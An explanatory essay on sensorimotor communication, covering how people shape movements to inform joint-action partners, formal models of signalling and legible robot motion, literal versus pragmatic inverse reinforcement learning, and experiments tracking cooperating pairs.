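# How people shape their movements to inform partners, and what robots and AI assistants should infer from demonstrations

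## Movements that inform a partner, and two ways a machine can read them

People who do physical work together often change how they move so that a partner can tell what is coming. When two people carry a sofa towards a staircase, one walking forwards and the other backwards, only the one walking forwards can see the steps. *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes how that person may exaggerate an upward movement of the sofa to warn the other that stairs are close. In a similar example from *The body talks* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues), one of two people carrying a table pushes it firmly in a certain direction, which moves the table and lets the partner feel where it should go.

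Psychologists use the term sensorimotor communication, or signalling, for changing the form of a useful action so that it also informs somebody while still doing its job. The measurable form of a movement, called its kinematics, consists of its path, height, speed and timing and, for a grasp, how wide the hand opens. Signalling matters most in joint action, which Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, define as social interaction in which two or more people coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their surroundings. In experiments, usually only one participant, the sender, knows the goal, and the other, the receiver, has to work it out from the sender's movement. Many studies call the two "leader" and "follower".

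Speech and gesture can also inform a partner, but through a channel separate from the action itself. A volleyball player who shouts "left" informs with the voice and plays the ball with the arms, while one who exaggerates the pass uses the arms for both. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, treat this use of one channel for both purposes as the defining feature of sensorimotor communication. A wave or a nod lacks this feature because it only communicates. Strangers can signal through their actions without an agreed code, because the receiver only has to know roughly how such a movement normally goes. Signalling takes the sender extra effort, since the exaggerated path is seldom the easiest one. A signal can also mislead, as when a footballer feints.

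Movement also reveals information that nobody means to send. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2014) argue in *The visible face of intention* that intentions become visible in ordinary movement, even when no message is involved. Pezzulo and colleagues call this information transfer and distinguish it from communication. A gazelle's tracks may inform a lion, but the gazelle does not run in order to leave them. People walking side by side similarly influence each other's pace without planning to.

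A signal differs from a leak in its purpose, which a recording of the movement does not show directly. Researchers disagree about how much purpose to require. Pezzulo and colleagues treat signalling as an intentional strategy, while Dockendorff and colleagues count an action as communicative whenever it can help an observer predict the actor's goals, whatever the actor intended. The broader definition is convenient for experiments on observers, but it is less useful for designing machines that learn from people, because what a movement is evidence of depends on its purpose. For example, someone who lifts a sofa unusually high while carrying it with a partner may be signalling that there are stairs, may have misjudged the weight, or may just want the sofa higher.

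### From behaviour to reward

Robotics now relies heavily on learning from demonstration, in which engineers train a machine on examples of a person doing the task. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. One of them, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data that people produced by remote control. Another, GR00T N1.7, learned from 20,000 hours of video filmed from a human point of view. A machine trained to reproduce such actions will also reproduce any exaggeration in them.

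A more ambitious approach is to infer what the person wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) represents this as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a score, and infers the function from the person's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour pursues it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers often cannot write down the right reward for something as ordinary as cleaning a table, and that a machine that has learned the reward can act sensibly in situations that no demonstration covered. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

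Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. Someone who walks around a lawn may dislike wet shoes, may be obeying a sign, or may not care either way. A reward function that scores everything at zero fits any behaviour, because no action then scores higher than another. Early methods therefore looked for a reward under which the demonstration scored clearly higher than every alternative. Real demonstrations are too uneven for that, so later methods treated the link between reward and behaviour as probabilistic.

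The usual link is the noisily optimal model, also called the Boltzmann model:

P(action | reward) ∝ exp(value of the action / temperature)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect from taking it and acting well from then on. Dividing each action's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions gives that action's probability. The temperature sets how noisy the person's choices are. If two actions differ in value by one point, the person picks the better one about 98 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.25, about 73 per cent at 1, and only about 52 per cent at 10.

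Economists use the same formula for consumer and career choices. In their version, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the randomness may come from the person responding to things the analyst cannot see, rather than from mistakes. Under either interpretation, the formula does not represent a wish to inform somebody. If a person takes a detour to communicate something, a machine using this model can only attribute the detour to noise or to a liking for something along the way.

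The machine then runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | action) ∝ P(action | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is the prior, the machine's belief before it has seen anything. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its separate actions. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this treatment in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). It gives a probability for every candidate reward, whereas earlier methods returned a single answer, and it remains standard. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) still builds on the Boltzmann model, but criticises ordinary IRL for treating all demonstrations as products of the same process. This matters here because a person may do a task at one time and show it to somebody at another.

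### Literal and pedagogic people, literal and pragmatic machines

Ho, Littman and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Showing versus Doing* (2026; first presented in 2016) with the example of a cook handling raw chicken. A cook alone in the kitchen works efficiently and avoids contaminating other food. With a novice watching, the cook may wash their hands for a conspicuously long time, because the novice needs to learn that raw meat must not touch anything else. The cook's behaviour differs even though the reward function is the same.

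Four definitions follow, each built on the one before it:

- A literal demonstrator does the task and ignores what an observer will conclude. The noisily optimal model describes this person.
- A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is literal, and applies Bayes' rule to that model.
- A pedagogic demonstrator chooses behaviour partly for what it will teach. In the formal models this person anticipates what a literal learner would conclude from each possible demonstration, and favours those that lead it to the truth.
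- A pragmatic learner assumes that the demonstrator is pedagogic, and applies Bayes' rule to *that* model. Some papers call it a pedagogic robot.

Ho and colleagues write the pedagogic choice as

P(demonstration | reward) ∝ (literal learner's belief in that reward after the demonstration)^α

where α measures how hard the teacher tries. At zero the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher settles on the single most informative demonstration. Their example from ordinary teaching is the concept "even number". Drawn at random with replacement, the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely, but only the second would stop a pupil from concluding that the concept is "the number two". A pupil who knows that the teacher is trying to help can go further and draw stronger conclusions from the same examples, as Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward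 and inverse models*, point out. This is the case for building pragmatic machines.

The argument also applies to machines that act alongside the person. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game (formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a cooperative game in which the human knows the shared objective and the machine must infer it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that traditional inverse reinforcement learning assumes an expert acting alone. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to act differently, in ways that reveal the goal, because a machine that understands the goal will help reach it.

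### A walk on the pavement

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a single walk. A robot knows that walking on pavement is always allowed but has to learn whether walking on grass is. It watches a person walk to a goal they could reach equally well on either surface. Before the walk, the robot assigns a probability of 1/2 to grass being allowed and 1/2 to it being forbidden.

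If grass is allowed, the two routes have the same value, so a literal walker takes each with probability 1/2. If grass is forbidden, the penalty rules that route out and the walker takes the pavement. Suppose the robot sees the person on the pavement. A literal learner calculates

P(forbidden | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

A pedagogic walker can anticipate that sum. When grass is allowed, taking the pavement would leave the literal learner with a belief of only 1/3 in the truth, whereas stepping on the grass would raise it to 1, because nobody in this example walks on forbidden grass. So the pedagogic walker always takes the grass when it is allowed, and the pavement otherwise. A pragmatic learner that sees the person on the pavement reasons that a teacher with permission to use the grass would have used it:

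P(forbidden | pavement) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

Assuming a more careful walker cannot raise the literal learner's belief in "forbidden" above 2/3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this kind of limit an inference ceiling. It appears whenever the observed action is among the best ones under both hypotheses. With a prior of 1/4 on "forbidden", the literal learner would reach only 2/5, so it would still assign a higher probability to the grass being fine to walk on.

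The pragmatic learner can be certain only if the teacher is flawless. With α = 1 in Ho and colleagues' formula, the pedagogic walker takes permitted grass three times out of four. A pragmatic learner that accounted for this would assign a probability of only 4/5 to the grass being forbidden after seeing the walker take the pavement. With α = 2, the walker takes permitted grass nine times out of ten, and the learner's probability rises to 10/11. Much of a pragmatic machine's gain therefore comes from its estimate of how consistently people teach, which has to be measured.

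Misspecification is a mismatch between the machine's model of the person and how the person behaves. It can happen in two directions here. The table shows the belief in "forbidden" after a single walk on the pavement.

| Who is walking | Belief the walk justifies | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal demonstrator | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 (too strong) |
| Pedagogic demonstrator | 1 | 2/3 (too weak) | 1 |

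A literal learner wastes information when the walker is pedagogic. After one walk on the pavement, the person has in effect answered the question, but the robot still gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3. After five such walks, it gives "forbidden" a probability of 32/33.

A pragmatic learner with a literal walker reads a message into a coin toss. When grass is allowed, half of all literal walkers take the pavement for no particular reason, and each of them convinces the robot that grass is forbidden. Of all the pavement walks that literal people make in this example, one in three happens where grass is allowed, and the pragmatic learner is certain and wrong every time. Nor can it easily recover. Once "allowed" has a probability of zero, Bayes' rule cannot bring it back, so a later walk across the lawn would leave the robot with no hypothesis that fits. (A model with some noise in it would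 soften this.)

The example slightly overstates the pragmatic learner's advantage. If each robot only had to pick the likelier answer, both would choose "forbidden" after pavement and "allowed" after grass. They differ only in confidence, which matters when a robot can ask before acting or when one error does more harm than the other. A robot that is 2/3 sure the grass is forbidden has reason to ask, unlike one that is certain. Needlessly avoiding grass does little harm, but walking on it because of the remaining 1/3 chance that it is allowed may do more if the lawn is a seedbed. Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking of the two mismatches, under which the literal learner is the safer choice.

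### Evidence that bears on the choice

Whether a machine should read people literally or pragmatically depends on how people behave, and no single method can establish that. Formal models of signalling predict when a message is worth its effort, so designers can use them to judge where to expect one. Motion tracking can then show whether senders move differently when a partner lacks information, although a difference in movement alone does not prove intent. Perception experiments test whether receivers notice the change and interpret it correctly, which matters because senders have little reason to keep producing a signal that human observers miss.

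In grid-world experiments, people steer a marker across coloured squares on a screen. The movement isn't natural, but the reward function is known, so researchers can count how often a learner recovers it from people who are teaching and from people who are not. Proofs and simulations show how much a pragmatic machine gains when its model of the person is right and how much it loses when the model is wrong, but not how often the model is right. Trials with robots and software assistants bear most directly on what a machine should infer from people, because people may not teach a machine as they would teach another person, and someone who doubts that the machine will notice a signal may not bother to send one.

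## Models of when and how much to signal through movement

Signalling takes effort, so a sender has to decide whether a signal is worth it and how large to make it. In their 2013 theory, Pezzulo and colleagues assume that partners try to make the joint action succeed, rather than each doing their own half as well as possible. Someone lifting one end of a table wants the tabletop to stay level, which depends partly on what the person at the other end expects. Moving awkwardly can then make sense if the partner gains more from it than the sender loses.

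### What the observer infers

Pezzulo and colleagues represent each action the sender might perform, such as reaching left or right, as a typical path with some variation around it. This internal model gives the probability of the hand being in any position at each moment of the action. They assume that the observer has the same internal models, since both partners can perform the same actions, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which action produced the movement so far. The observer's prior might be that a volleyball player usually passes to the left. This observer is a literal learner because they assume the sender is moving normally. The sender's task is to raise the probability that this observer assigns to the true action.

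### How the sender shifts the movement

The sender signals the intended action by making the movement less like the alternatives, which Pezzulo and colleagues call dissimilation. In their model, the sender draws candidate positions from the normal version of the action and tends to discard those also likely under a competing action. The remaining candidates still belong to the intended action, so the hand still reaches the object. Each alternative has a weight that sets how strongly the sender avoids it, and when all the weights are zero, the movement is normal.

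As an illustration, take two reaches that each vary around their typical path with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Someone reaching right discards each candidate position with a probability equal to its likelihood under the left-hand reach, divided by the peak of that likelihood. The result depends on how far apart the two typical paths are at that moment:

| Distance between the typical paths | Candidates discarded | Average shift away from the left-hand path |
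| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | 71% | 0 cm |
| 1 cm | 55% | 0.61 cm |
| 2 cm | 26% | 0.35 cm |
| 4 cm | 1% | 0.03 cm |

This is why the model puts most of the change early in the movement. At the start, both reaches occupy the same place, so discarding positions cannot favour either one. The shift is largest soon afterwards, when the paths have begun to separate but still overlap heavily. Once they are 4 cm apart, positions that are normal for one reach are rare for the other, so there is almost nothing to discard. A late shift is also riskier, because the hand is about to close on the object. Pezzulo and colleagues mention footballers who disguise a penalty kick and then miss the goal.

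### What a shift costs and what it buys

The theory measures the cost of signalling by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the signalling movement and the normal one. This is the average, over positions drawn from the signalling movement, of

log [P(position | signalling movement) / P(position | normal movement)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the signalling movement and the normal one is zero when the two are the same, and it grows as the signalling movement visits positions that are rare in the normal one. For two bell curves with the same spread, it equals the squared shift divided by twice the variance. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, a shift of 1 cm gives a divergence of 0.5, and a shift of 2 cm gives 2.

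The divergence stands in for muscular effort, awkward posture and the mental work of planning an unfamiliar movement. It does so only roughly, since the model contains no muscles or joints, as Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge. Oddly, if the standard deviation were 0.5 cm, the divergence for the same 1 cm shift would be 2 instead of 0.5, although raising an arm by a centimetre takes a steady person no more energy than an unsteady one.

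To estimate the benefit of a given shift in movement, the sender simulates the observer's calculation and predicts how probable the true action would look. The benefit depends on this probability and the threshold at which the observer settles on an answer. The relationship follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, so extra certainty is worth most near the threshold and little beyond it.

The remaining quantity, λ, is the amount of signalling. It is zero for a normal movement and can change during the movement. *Using sensorimotor communication to enhance on-line social interactions* (Pezzulo and Vesper, 2016) describes λ as the result of weighing the leader's biomechanical effort against the improvement in the follower's recognition.

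### A worked example with two reaches

A simplified example with made-up numbers illustrates the trade-off. A person reaches for one of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. Halfway through an ordinary reach, the hand's position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, centred on −1 cm for the left target and +1 cm for the right. If an observer with no prior expectation sees the hand at x cm, the odds in favour of the right target are exp(2x). At 1 cm the odds are about 7.4 to 1, which corresponds to a belief of 0.88 that the person is reaching for the right target. At 2 cm they are about 55 to 1, a belief of 0.98.

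Shifting the hand from 1 cm to 2 cm therefore raises the observer's belief in the truth by 0.10. Suppose the shift carries a penalty of k × (shift in cm)², with k in the same units as belief. The full centimetre is then worthwhile only if k is below about 0.10, and the sender should usually choose a smaller shift. With k = 0.1, the gain from the full centimetre barely matches the penalty, while the best shift, 4.7 mm, raises the belief to 0.95 with a penalty of only 0.02.

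The best shift changes with the effort cost and with what the observer expected before the reach:

| Prior belief in the (true) right-hand target | Cost of a 1 cm shift (k) | Belief after a normal reach | Best shift | Belief after the best shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 4.7 mm | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.9 mm | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.6 mm | 0.994 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 13 mm | 0.84 |

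The table illustrates the theory's two main predictions, that people should signal less when signalling takes more effort and more when the observer is more uncertain. "Uncertain" is slightly imprecise, because the largest shift in the table is for an observer who firmly expects the wrong target, and who is therefore not uncertain in the ordinary sense. Signalling should increase with how far the movement can bring the observer towards the truth.

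The best shift never quite reaches zero here, because the penalty grows with the square of the shift and is almost nothing for the first millimetre. In an experiment, a shift of 0.6 mm would probably be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation in people's movements. If planning an unusual movement also adds a fixed penalty, as seems plausible, the sender would do better not to signal at all to someone who already knows.

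Researchers have also modelled this trade-off with game theory. *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions* (2015) describes a game in which two players each control one dimension of a shared movement. Only the sender knows where the target is, and the sender's movements are costly signals. Pezzulo and colleagues report in *The body talks* that players signalled less when signals cost more and when the receiver was less uncertain.

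### Three tests, one of them with human data

In the first of three tests in their 2013 paper, Pezzulo and colleagues generated 100 noisy examples each of an invented leftward and rightward reach, whose early parts overlapped strongly, and trained an internal model on each set. A simulated observer then recognised the action sooner and more accurately when the movement came from the signalling version. This confirms that the method works as designed, but it provides no evidence about people.

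The second test used movements that Sacheli and colleagues had recorded from pairs of people grasping a bottle-shaped object together. Only the leader knew whether to grasp the top or the bottom, and leaders raised their path for the top and lowered it for the bottom. Pezzulo and colleagues trained the internal models on trials that required no signalling, then generated movements with various values of λ and compared them with the leaders' movements. The model reproduced the leaders' movements poorly when λ was zero, but the error fell close to zero with signalling, and the fit was best when λ varied during the movement.

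This is weaker support than it may sound. A model with an adjustable λ cannot fit worse than the same model with λ fixed at zero, and Pezzulo and colleagues chose a separate λ for each time step to match the movements the model then had to reproduce. The fit shows that leaders moved away from the alternative roughly as dissimilation describes, but not that they weighed effort against benefit, because λ was read off the data instead of predicted from that trade-off. Pezzulo and colleagues say that the choice of λ still needs a model. They suggest that leaders may stop signalling once the follower's movement shows understanding, but also that deviating may become harder near the object. Both would make λ fall towards the end of the reach.

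For the third test, they returned to invented data and added a central target between the left and right ones. Distinguishing a leftward reach from a central one took a larger and longer deviation than distinguishing it from a rightward one. A sender who thinks the observer is choosing between left and right may therefore stop deviating too early if the observer is choosing between left and centre. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that when the alternatives are unknown or too numerous, a sender can exaggerate whatever is distinctive about the action, as a speaker does by saying "hoooouse".

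### Choosing a different route

The 2013 theory covers only changes to the form of a single action and leaves out the receiver's behaviour. *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) addressed both gaps with a simulated maze of 21 locations, in which two agents have to press the same button together, either red or blue. From each starting point, a three-move route through a central corridor reveals the colour only on the last move. On a five-move route around the edge, the first sideways step already suggests one colour.

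Each agent scores its possible routes by how far the predicted outcome differs from the preferred one and how uncertain the route would leave the agent about what will happen. The leader knows which button to press but is initially unsure whether the follower will press the same one. The follower knows only that they must both press the same colour. In the simulation, the leader took the longer route to help the follower infer the colour. When neither agent had a strong preference, they settled on a button by watching each other.

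The cost-benefit idea thus applies to choosing between whole plans as well as to shaping a reach, and choosing between plans is closer to what a person does when demonstrating a task. But Maisto and colleagues compare their simulations with human behaviour only in general terms, noting that human leaders also adjust their behaviour to help followers. They do not estimate from people's choices how many extra moves a leader would accept.

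### Legible and predictable robots

When a robot is the sender, the same idea becomes a planning method, which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced in *Legibility and predictability of robot motion* (2013). *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) explains that predictable motion is what someone who already knows the goal would expect, while legible motion lets someone who does not know the goal work it out early. The two often conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that when two targets are side by side, a straight path is efficient and predictable but ambiguous. Curving early takes longer but is more legible.

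(Psychologists sometimes use "predictable" in another sense, for movements that vary little from one repetition to the next. That also helps a partner, but it does not tell them which of two goals the sender has.)

The robot's planner needs a model of the observer. In the version that *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses, the observer judges each goal by how little of a detour the path so far would be:

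P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour)

detour = length so far + shortest remaining distance − shortest distance from the start

This closely resembles the noisily optimal model, with path length as the cost. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on earlier moments. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), for instance, each moment is weighted by the time remaining.

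Suppose a robot arm starts 30 cm away from two cups, which stand 10 cm to the left and right of its centre line, and every 10 cm of detour counts as one unit. If the arm heads straight for the right-hand cup, the observer's belief that it is reaching for that cup is 0.57 after 10 cm of forward progress. If it first moves diagonally until it is in line with the cup, then straight ahead, the belief at the same point is 0.70, but the path is 8 per cent longer. The belief is 0.88 on both paths when the arm arrives, so the longer path helps only if the observer can use the information before then.

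Maximising legibility alone could produce excessively long paths, so Dragan and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to length, which plays the same role as the human sender's effort. They also write this penalty with λ, but here a larger λ means less exaggeration. The observer formula above contains no prior belief, so a robot that uses it will exaggerate just as much for someone who already knows the goal. To avoid this, designers would have to add the prior or switch legibility on only when somebody needs it.

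In a later trial by Dragan and colleagues, people had to predict the robot's goal and act on their prediction. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) reports that legible paths in this trial made the robot easier to interpret, the interaction more fluent, and people's sense of collaboration stronger. Donnarumma, Dindo and Pezzulo (2018) argue in *Sensorimotor Communication for Humans and Robots* that people would find it easier to work with robots that can signal.

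A robot can also signal something other than its own goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot that helps a person steer moves in a way that reveals its estimate of what the person wants, which gives the person a chance to notice a mistake. These results suggest that people can use a robot's signals and that a fairly simple model of the observer is enough to produce them, but they do not establish that people signal to robots.

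### Does a good fit show an intention to communicate?

A model can reproduce a leader's raised arm almost perfectly even if the leader was not trying to inform anyone. The leader may simply be more careful in front of a partner, or may have picked up a habit. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that an observer could in principle test for communication by asking whether the normal or the signalling version of an action better explains what they saw. But in the two-reach example, a single movement is weak evidence of signalling. Suppose a signalled reach to the right is centred on 2 cm instead of 1 cm, again with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Seeing the hand at exactly 2 cm makes the observer 98 per cent sure of the target, but raises the probability that the movement was a signal only from 50 to 62 per cent. Five such movements would raise it to 92 per cent.

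Dockendorff, Sebanz and Knoblich (2019), in *Deviations from optimality should be an integral part of a working definition*, propose defining sensorimotor communication partly by its departure from efficient movement. Researchers can measure this departure, but it doesn't by itself distinguish communication from clumsiness.

In *The body talks*, Pezzulo and colleagues address whether signalling is intentional mainly by adopting a weaker definition of "intentional". The movement must result from a strategic weighing of costs and benefits, but the sender need not be conscious of it. As evidence, they look for flexibility. People should change their movements in joint action but not when acting alone, and the change should depend on what the partner does not know and on the message. They concede that existing data do not settle whether the weighing is explicit, or whether senders also want the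 receiver to recognise that they are communicating.

This reply shifts the burden of proof from how well a model fits to experiments that vary what the partner knows, which are a better test. But people who adapt their movements to a partner may still be acting out of habit. Someone who has learned to exaggerate whenever a partner hesitates would pass most of these tests without weighing whether to signal. For a machine that learns from people, such a habit would be nearly as useful as a deliberate signal, because either way the movement carries more information about the goal when the observer lacks it. However, people might not exaggerate for a robot that doesn't hesitate in a way they can recognise.

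## Experiments that track the movements of cooperating pairs

To test whether people shape their movements for a partner, psychologists give two people a task they can only complete together, tell one of them the target, and record how both move. Vesper and colleagues describe this design as typical in their 2017 review. The pair usually has to arrive at the same moment or choose matching objects, without talking. Cameras or magnetic sensors record hand position about a hundred times a second.

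The conclusions that the recordings support depend on what the leader's movements are compared with. A leader who moves differently from a follower may be signalling, or may just be surer of where to go. Comparing leaders with people acting alone removes this difference in certainty, but people may move differently in company even when they have nothing to communicate. The strictest comparison keeps the leader, the partner and the task the same and changes only what the partner knows or can see.

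### Leaders make the options look more different

In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) seated seven pairs of strangers opposite each other. Each person had a bottle-shaped object with a thin top that required a fingertip grip and a wide bottom that required a whole-hand grip. On every trial, one person heard a tone that meant "top" or "bottom". The other heard only the word "same" or "opposite", and so had to watch their partner. Both had to grasp at the same time, and they earned more money the more often they did so. Nobody mentioned leading or following, and the two people swapped types of instruction from block to block.

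These are the recordings that Pezzulo and colleagues later modelled, in which people raised their wrists higher for the top, and kept them lower for the bottom, when leading than when following. Leaders also opened their fingers less for the thin part, repeated that grip more consistently, and reached their peak speed earlier. A common measure for such differences is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. By convention 0.8 already counts as large. Converted to this scale, the results of Sacheli and colleagues come to about 1.1 for wrist height, 1.8 for grip opening, 1.7 for the consistency of the grip and 1.6 for the timing of peak speed. (Their statistics treat the 14 people as independent although they worked in pairs, which makes the results look somewhat firmer than they are.)

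These differences between leaders and followers could come from how either of them moved. Followers took longer to start moving. When they had to grasp the bottom while the leader grasped the top, they drifted upwards, apparently copying the leader by accident, and the more they drifted, the worse the pair's timing was (a correlation of −0.29). Leaders can speed up early simply because they have nothing to wait for. The wrist heights are ambiguous too, because a follower who does not yet know which part to grasp may aim between the two, which would make a leader's ordinary reach look exaggerated by comparison.

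A later experiment avoids this problem by comparing leaders with leaders. In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, Vesper and Richardson (2014) asked pairs to tap a series of targets in synchrony, but only the leader knew where the targets were. Leaders lifted their hands higher than they otherwise would, and the extra height depended on the distance to the next target, so the follower could tell from the height which target was coming. Leaders stopped exaggerating when part of the movement was hidden from the follower.

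The leaders knew the targets in both conditions, so knowledge alone cannot explain the higher taps. The partner was also present in both, so a general tendency to be careful around other people cannot easily explain them either. Full vision also linked the two people's movements more closely, so some of the change might come from the leader reacting to the follower. But the follower did not know the distance to the next target, so the follower is an unlikely source of taps that reflected it.

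### What partners do when they cannot see each other

People who cannot signal visually still have ways of coordinating. Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2016), in *The role of shared visual information for joint action coordination*, asked 16 pairs to steer a mouse cursor to a target between two adjacent screens, as fast as possible and in time with each other. An obstacle blocked the direct route on half the trials. Both people always had the same target and obstacle, and knew it, so neither had to tell the other where to go. In one condition, a cardboard partition hid the partner's screen and hand, leaving only a tone when the partner arrived. The other condition had no partition. Each person also did the task alone, before and after the joint trials.

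| Condition | Average time to target | Variability of that time | Area under the curve of the path | Gap between arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, before | 705 ms | 152 ms | 115 cm² | – |
| Together, partner hidden | 603 ms | 108 ms | 115 cm² | 119 ms |
| Together, partner visible | 659 ms | 125 ms | 125 cm² | 109 ms |
| Alone, after | 576 ms | 111 ms | 120 cm² | – |

People moved faster and more regularly when their partner was hidden, and took wider curves when their partner was visible (d = 0.96 for the difference between the two conditions). Vesper and colleagues interpret the regularity as a way to be predictable without sending any message, and the curves as signals about when the person moving will arrive.

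The last row of the table weakens the first interpretation, because people who had practised were just as regular when they went back to working alone. Vesper and colleagues reply that in the hidden condition the pairs with the steadiest timing also arrived closest together, and that in earlier work they found this link only when people were trying to synchronise. The second effect is also smaller when compared with the last row, since the curves in the visible condition were 9 per cent larger than in the first solo block but only 5 per cent larger than in the last one. Practice cannot explain the difference between the hidden and visible conditions, however, because half the pairs did them in the opposite order.

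Two findings are evidence against the idea that people curved more because glancing at a second screen distracted them from steering. Pairs who curved more arrived closer together in time, and the best-coordinated pairs were those whose curves were large relative to their variation from trial to trial (a correlation of 0.62). Distraction would more likely have made timing worse. However, these comparisons cover only 16 pairs, in a statistical model with four predictors. Vesper and colleagues did not test how a partner would infer an arrival time from a wider curve. They did rule out simple copying, because the curves were also wider on trials when one person went above the obstacle and the other below.

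Seeing each other did not reliably improve the pairs' timing. If the curves were signals, people put extra effort into a method that worked about as well as keeping a steady pace, which we would not expect if they strictly weighed effort against benefit. Vesper and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to signal when they can see each other.

Musicians provide a less artificial case. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, a review of sensorimotor communication, describes an experiment in which expert pianists played duets while the experimenters restricted how much of the shared sound they could hear. The pianists compensated for the reduced sound by raising their fingers higher, which made their movements more informative, and they stayed in time.

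A machine that uses the noisily optimal model to learn from people treats a person who moves very regularly as precise, and draws strong conclusions from each movement. It treats a person who adds wide curves as careless and draws weaker conclusions, even though people using either strategy may be trying equally hard to be understood.

### Time as a signal

Senders can also change how long a movement takes. People normally move faster towards targets that are further away, so extra distance adds less time than it would at a constant speed. Vesper (2016) explained in a workshop talk that leaders who wanted to tell a follower which target they meant kept their speed more constant across targets, which made the durations differ more.

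Suppose, for illustration, that reaches of 10, 20 and 40 cm normally take 300, 400 and 500 ms, each with a standard deviation of 100 ms. The durations for neighbouring targets are then only one standard deviation apart, so a partner would often confuse the targets. If the sender made every reach at the average speed of the shortest one, the reaches would take 300, 600 and 1,200 ms, and neighbouring durations would be three and six standard deviations apart. The real gain would be smaller, because longer movements also tend to vary more. Vesper likewise measures the clarity of a signal as the difference in duration divided by its variability.

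The published version of this work, *Modulating action duration to establish nonconventional communication* (2017), reports that followers did better the clearer the signal was, and that informed people preferred to keep the message separate from the useful part of the action when they could. People may therefore signal through the movement itself partly as a fallback. Someone who can press a button or speak to a robot might do that and move as they normally would, which would be closer to what a literal learner expects.

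A pause can signal to a partner much as a slow movement can. *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies dwell time, which is how long the sender stays on a target. Dwelling doesn't change the path, so a machine that records only positions would miss it. A machine that also records timing might misclassify it as hesitation.

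People can also use the timing of one step to signal a later one. In Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues (2025), *Joint action partners modulate the first step of an action sequence*, people changed the timing of the first part of a two-part action so that a partner could predict where the whole sequence was heading. Partners understood these changes and coordinated successfully, and in a second experiment early attempts to communicate were key to that success. This complicates learning from demonstrations of longer tasks. If a person reaches slowly for a cup to indicate which shelf it will go on, a learner that evaluates each step separately will try to explain the slow reach by something about the cup.

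### Signals for weight, and a switch to symbols

In most of these experiments the signal resembles its meaning, as when a high movement indicates a high target. *When Height Carries Weight* (Schmitz, Vesper and colleagues, 2018) removed that resemblance by having pairs communicate about weight. Each person had three tubes that looked identical but weighed 70, 170 and 270 g. The informed person grasped a tube and paused with a hand on it. The partner then picked one of their own, and both placed their tubes on a scale, which balanced if the weights matched. Guessing would have succeeded a third of the time.

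Schmitz and colleagues ran four experiments with six pairs in each. In the first, which used plain white tubes, almost everybody signalled weight by the height of their grasp, typically holding light tubes near the top and heavy ones near the bottom. The grasp for medium tubes was 7.2 cm from the grasp for light ones and 7.8 cm from the grasp for heavy ones, on tubes less than 26 cm tall. Six other people who did the task alone grasped all the tubes at about the same height, with differences of under 1 cm that could easily be due to chance.

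In the later experiments the tubes had markings that the pairs could use as symbols:

| Markings on the tubes | How informed people signalled weight | Correct matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Grasp height (11 of 12 people), speed of the reach (1) | 92% |
| Three coloured stripes around the middle | Grasp height (3 of 6 pairs), speed (2), height of the path (1) | 87% |
| Nine coloured stripes from top to bottom | Grasp height (all 6 pairs) | 95% |
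| One dot at the bottom, two in the middle, three at the top | Grasping at the matching number of dots (7 of 12 people) | 81% |

No pair agreed on a code such as "blue means heavy", even when the stripes covered the whole tube, but most people did switch to using the dots. Schmitz and colleagues had put three dots at the top to make this switch visible, since people who used the dots would have to grasp heavy tubes high up, against the usual habit. In the first experiment, all 11 people who used grasp height had held light tubes at the top, while in the fourth only two of nine did.

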